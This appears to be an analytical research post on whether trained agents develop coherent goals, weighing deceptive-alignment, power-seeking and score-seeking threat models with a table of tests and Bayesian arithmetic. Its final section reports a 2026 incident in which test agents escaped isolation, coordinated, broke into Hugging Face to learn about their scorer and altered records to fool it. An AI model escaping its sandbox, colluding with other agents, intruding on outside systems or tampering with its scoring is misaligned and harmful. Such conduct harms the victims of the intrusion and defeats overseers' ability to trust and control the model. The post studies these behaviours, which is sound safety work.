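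The study covers one model at one size. To compare checkpoints, a tester could train the same kind of probe on each and count the moves that are bad even given the agent's own beliefs. If only skill is growing, the agent's beliefs should become more accurate while the share of moves that go against them stays about the same. If that share also falls, in unfamiliar grids as well as familiar ones, the agent is getting better at acting on its beliefs, and greater knowledge of the grid would not explain the improvement.

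## Judging what a result says about the threat models

If someone ran these tests on DI-star and found that, after allowing for skill, its later checkpoints were no more coherent than its earlier ones, some arguments about AI risk would lose support. Others would be unaffected because they don't rely on an agent having one fixed utility function.

### What each threat model assumes

The threat model that depends most on coherence is the one safety researchers call deceptive alignment or scheming. An AI system acquires a goal its developers did not intend, works out that training would remove the goal if it showed, and behaves well until training is over. The system has to give up some of what it wants now for a much later gain, and keep the same goal throughout training. DragonGod thinks this takes a very high degree of coherence, because the goal has to be unusually resistant to change.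 That seems mostly right, though the system wouldn't have to meet the full definition of coherence. It could have inconsistent preferences about most things and still protect one goal that it never trades away. But that goal does have to stay the same over time and survive the move from training to use, so evidence that an agent's aims change with its situation counts directly against this threat model.

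A second argument, instrumental convergence, is that money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will all seek them. The strongest form, in which the agent accumulates power without limit, assumes a goal that is never satisfied and applies everywhere. A weaker form needs only a task in which resources help. The agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to open chests kept collecting keys it could not use, so a learned tendency can produce hoarding without any overall goal. DragonGod accepts that weakly coherent systems might seek power too, but expects this to look very different from what the classic arguments describe. A system with ten separate tendencies, nine of which work better with more computing power, might seek computing power quite steadily even if the tendencies conflict over everything else.

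Other people expect systems to make themselves coherent. In the discussion of DragonGod's post, one commenter imagined a superintelligent system examining its context-dependent motives and deciding to refine them into something like a utility function, to get more of what it wants. DragonGod replied that this assumes the conclusion, and said that they would refuse a pill that turned them into an expected-utility maximiser. The commenter's argument doesn't require systems to start out strongly coherent, so finding that today's agents lack strong coherence hardly affects it. It depends on whether a system with mixed motives would choose to unify them, and no StarCraft or Dota agent can make that choice.

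The last threat, harm from competent systems whose aims are local or keep changing, does not require strong coherence. Several critics made this point when Sohl-Dickstein argued from his survey that superhuman pursuit of a wrong goal was unlikely. One observed that people are much less consistent than amoebas, yet kill them all the time by cleaning the kitchen. Another suggested multiplying a system's intelligence by its coherence and restating the old arguments in terms of the product. To use made-up numbers, if intelligence rose tenfold while coherence halved, the product would still be five times as large. An estimate of what a system can achieve in practice already includes whatever it loses through inconsistency, so discounting the danger again for incoherence counts the same weakness twice.

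Some safety researchers worry about a local aim they call score-seeking. A score-seeking model tries to get a high score from whatever is grading its current work, regardless of instructions or side effects. These researchers think such a model would have to be more capable than a schemer before it threatened human control, but that at some point its surest way to a high score would be to take power from the people grading it.

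### What each test would show

The table shows what a tester should expect from later checkpoints if training gives a game-playing agent strong coherence, contextual heuristics or narrow skill. If training adds only narrow skill, the agent gets better at the usual positions of its own game, but in unfamiliar positions its play deteriorates before a tester can see any aim.

| Test | Strong coherence | Contextual heuristics | Narrow skill at one game | Same under all three? |
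|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEG in familiar positions | Rises | Rises | Rises | **Yes** |
| Utility function fitted in familiar positions, tried in new ones | Predicts better with training | Stops improving or breaks down | Predicts little better than chance | No |
| Agent-or-device comparison in new positions | Goal predicts best | Rules predict best in some situations | Neither predicts well | No |
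| Error-incoherence over replays | Can rise or fall | Can rise or fall | Can rise or fall | **Yes** |
| Winning set against a rival attraction on new maps | One aim throughout, right or wrong | Competent play, but the aim changes | Poor play, no clear aim | No |
| Opponents trained to exploit the agent | Some losses | Some losses | Some losses | **Yes** |
| Preference cycles among familiar objects in one context | Few | Few | Few | **Yes** |
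| Rankings compared across contexts | Ranking holds | Ranking sometimes reverses | Choices near chance in new contexts | No |
| Probes for future plans | Succeed | Succeed | Succeed | **Yes** |
| Extra thinking time | Can help | Can help | Can help | **Yes** |
| Replacing a stored plan on familiar maps | Can redirect the agent | Can redirect the agent | Can redirect the agent | **Yes** |
| Planting good and bad plans | Keeps the good ones everywhere | Standard varies with the situation | Keeps the good ones on familiar maps only | No |
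| Changing a value in one task, testing another | Change usually carries over | Change usually stays in one task | The second task is beyond the agent | No |
| Share of ability used in familiar positions | Can rise | Can rise | Can rise | **Yes** |
| Large and small networks of equal skill on new maps | Larger one fits one utility function better | No steady difference | No steady difference | No |

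Eight of the fifteen tests cannot tell the hypotheses apart. They are still useful for checking the testing tools, since a tester who probes a strong agent and finds nothing should first suspect that the probes are faulty. The other seven either put the agent in an unfamiliar situation or compare its behaviour across situations. The work on the two agents DragonGod named is of the kind that cannot tell the hypotheses apart. Raiman and colleagues probed OpenAI Five for future plans, and AlphaStar's designers trained opponents to exploit it.

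Even some of the seven are hard to interpret. If changing a value affects the agent in only one task, the unedited agent could still be strongly coherent. Comparing large and small networks can't distinguish contextual heuristics from narrow skill.

### How far one result should move an opinion

The hypotheses make some results likelier than others but rarely rule a result out. Suppose a tester decides that a certain result has a probability of 0.8 if training makes agents strongly coherent, and 0.6 if it gives them contextual heuristics. Bayes' rule says how the odds should change when the result comes in:

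new odds = old odds × P(result | strong coherence) / P(result | contextual heuristics)

The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33. Someone who gave strong coherence a probability of 50 per cent before the result should raise it to 57 per cent, and someone who started at 20 per cent should raise it to 25 per cent. The result would match what believers in strong coherence predicted, but it would give nobody much reason to change sides.

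A negative result on the same test shifts the odds more than a positive one. Its probability is 0.2 under strong coherence and 0.4 under contextual heuristics, so it halves the odds of strong coherence, and someone who gave strong coherence a 50 per cent chance would drop to 33 per cent.

A result with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1 would multiply the odds by 8. About seven of the weaker results would have the same effect if they were independent, but results from tests on the same checkpoints usually aren't. MEG, preference cycles and the share of ability used can all improve when an agent makes fewer mistakes, so success on all three may be only slightly stronger evidence than success on one.

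The tester should write both probabilities down before running the test, because it is easy to decide afterwards that one's own side had expected the result.

### Replies to a negative result

People who fear strongly coherent systems have three replies if the tests find no sign of growing coherence.

One commenter argued that a weakly coherent system could build a strongly coherent one without rewriting itself. DragonGod again answered that nobody can design a sophisticated mind by hand. The commenter replied that people or AI systems may learn to do so within a few years, and that an inefficient first version could then improve.

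Almost no result from StarCraft could refute this reply, which is both a strength and a weakness, because a test of what training produces can't show what an able engineer might one day build on purpose. The reply also requires the system to have a motive for building a successor. A system with many local aims has some reason not to build one that would override most of them, just as DragonGod would refuse the pill. Humans are the obvious counterexample, since companies are racing to build systems whose motives they can't fully control. If the reply is right, the practical problem becomes the weakly coherent systems that come first, because their aims will affect what they build.

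Another reply is that coherence appears only above some level of ability. One critic of Sohl-Dickstein's survey expected it to start well above the average human, and admitted that no experiment anyone could run today would test the crux of that belief. Thresholds do exist, since Pan and colleagues found abrupt changes in behaviour under flawed rewards. But unless people who give this reply say where the threshold is, they can dismiss any negative result by saying that the agent was below it.

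Suppose someone believes that, if training produces strong coherence at all, a test on DI-star has a 30 per cent chance of already detecting it. The probability of a negative result is then 0.7 if training does produce strong coherence. If a negative result is certain when training never does, getting one multiplies the odds in favour of strong coherence by 0.7, and a person at 50 per cent moves to 41 per cent. Someone who puts the chance of detection at zero should not change their view after a negative result, but they should not count a positive result from DI-star in their favour either. People who expect a threshold could also name an early sign, such as reversals between contexts becoming rarer as networks grow, and say at what network size they expect to see it.

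The third reply is that waiting for a demonstration means waiting too long. One commenter compared it to learning to steer a rocket only after the first launch, when there will be no second. If the first strongly coherent system is powerful enough to take control, people won't have proof of the danger until the disaster is already happening.

That is a good reason to prepare for something unlikely, as people do when they insure their houses against fire, but it doesn't make it more likely. The reply also doesn't settle which kind of system to prepare for. DragonGod expects most safety work designed for strongly coherent agents, including much of decision theory, to be useless for the systems people actually build. If researchers have to divide their time between the two kinds of system, even a modest change in the odds of strongly coherent agents being built should affect how they divide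 it.

### A positive result from a game with one way to win

If the tests find that coherence grows, an obvious objection is that StarCraft caused the increase. AlphaStar's main reward depended only on winning, losing or drawing, and an agent that stops working towards a win will lose. A system that writes software and answers medical questions has no such single measure of success, and may do best with different habits for each job. A narrow environment also makes simple rules look like goals. A device that reacts to one signal can seem to pursue an end until someone moves it outside the few situations where the reaction works.

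One clear case of ordinary training producing strong coherence, on unfamiliar maps and in tests that separate coherence from skill, would be strong evidence against the claim that learning can't produce it, but would tell us much less about how often this happens in open-ended work.

The same arithmetic shows how much is lost on the way. Suppose that if training generally produces strong coherence, even in open-ended settings, there is a 70 per cent chance that a StarCraft agent has it. If training doesn't generally do so, the chance is still 50 per cent, because the game favours single-mindedness. Take the weaker test from before, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6:

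- if training generally produces coherence: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.74
- if it does not: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.70

The ratio is 1.06, so the result provides almost no evidence. The stronger test, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, gives 0.59 and 0.45, a ratio of 1.31. Even an excellent test on a StarCraft agent therefore provides only weak evidence about systems in general if the game itself makes coherence likely. Past a certain point, the tester would learn more by choosing a different agent than by improving the test. The best choice would be an agent trained on many unrelated tasks with different rewards, so that nothing in its training required a single aim.

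### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Language-model agents train on many tasks, and in July 2026 some of them were strikingly persistent. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on a set of cybersecurity exercises called ExploitGym, and each agent was supposed to be cut off from the others. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 then took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI let them study the agents' messages and written reasoning.

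The agents that spent days working through other people's defences had much narrower motives than the single-minded maximiser of the classic arguments, though their behaviour looked a lot like that of one. Each exercise asked an agent to retrieve a piece of data by exploiting one specified weakness in a program, but in many exercises this was impossible, which the designers had not intended. The agents soon found another way to produce the right answers, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked.

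The investigators looked more closely at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. They counted every motive an agent expressed, so most agents appear in several rows.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or access | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
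| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

An AI model did the sorting, and Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check it carefully. Even so, the top two rows concern the exercise that the agents were trying to pass. OpenAI's technical report on the incident also describes the intrusion as a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the exercises. An aim that lasts only until the exercise ends can explain days of harmful effort as well as a permanent aim can. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog similarly wrote that the evidence did not establish a "persistent context-independent objective". Boudry, replying to a reader of his blog, contrasted the short-sighted objectives of such systems with the goals of evolved creatures, which persist across situations and include their own survival.

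There is some evidence that stubbornness carries over from one task to another. OpenAI found that in May, during training, an agent with a spreadsheet task had tried to get round its restrictions because it could not open the linked files. Others did something similar to find a missing protein database. Neither task had anything to do with hacking. But the agents' aims changed with the task, so they shared stubbornness more clearly than they shared a goal. Wanting a high score does not amount to having a single utility function over states, because a high score means a different outcome in every run, and such a function would have to rank those outcomes the same way whichever task the agent had.

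The goal "a high score for this agent" doesn't fit all the behaviour either. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempt so that others could learn from the results. One reasoned that its own prospects were already close to nothing, which made the sacrifice rational. Another agent removed a risky experiment minutes before submitting its answer, because the experiment might have made it fail the task. A utility function that weighed an agent's own score against its peers' scores could explain both cases, since the first agent had little left to lose. So could a habit of going along with other agents. The other agents sometimes put heavy pressure on volunteers, and one researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases.

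More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main phase quickly joined in, but one decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out. Another skipped a step that it considered an ethical risk but carried on with the rest. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of the same internal research model, so different training can't explain most such differences. Each copy had read different messages and had a different task, and chance also played a part. Contextual heuristics could easily explain these differences, although a single utility function combined with different information could also produce them.

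The incident also bears on deceptive alignment. The agents worked hard to alter the records of what they had done, but in the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the alterations were always aimed at the scorer. The agents made little effort to disguise their written reasoning and rarely considered how to avoid detection by people. A schemer protecting a long-term goal would have put more effort into hiding its intentions from people than into fooling the scorer. However, the investigators relied on AI models to read most of the material, and say they could have missed stronger examples.

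Habits learned in training may explain much of the persistence. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. OpenAI's technical report adds that the research model had trained when agents could already reach the internet and leave one another messages, which nobody had intended. Some safety researchers guess that training never rewarded breaking into an outside company, and infer that the agents can extend what they have learned to strategies new to them. If they are right, the incident is stronger evidence that the agents pursue an aim flexibly than that their aim is fixed.

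Model size does not obviously matter. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model that powered the remaining 5 per cent or so of the agents. That imbalance might reflect a difference in training, or how many copies of each model OpenAI had launched.

The investigation did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. A claim about a fixed goal depends on the answers to these questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* asks, for instance, whether such an agent would resist being turned off if shutdown would prevent it from getting a good score.

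One test is to ask a copy of the model to monitor the others. A model that cares only about its score should report them, because its score would depend on monitoring well, while copies that shared a long-term goal should cover for one another. But agents with a habit of helping their peers might also stay silent, so silence would be hard to interpret. A better experiment would give the same model a range of unrelated tasks in a sealed environment, convince it in half of them that nobody would score the result, and record how often it sought access it did not need. If it did so only when it expected a score, its aim was limited to scoring well on the task at hand. If it kept seeking extra access across all the tasks, scored or not, a goal that holds across contexts would become much more likely, though a general habit of gathering access could also explain the result.
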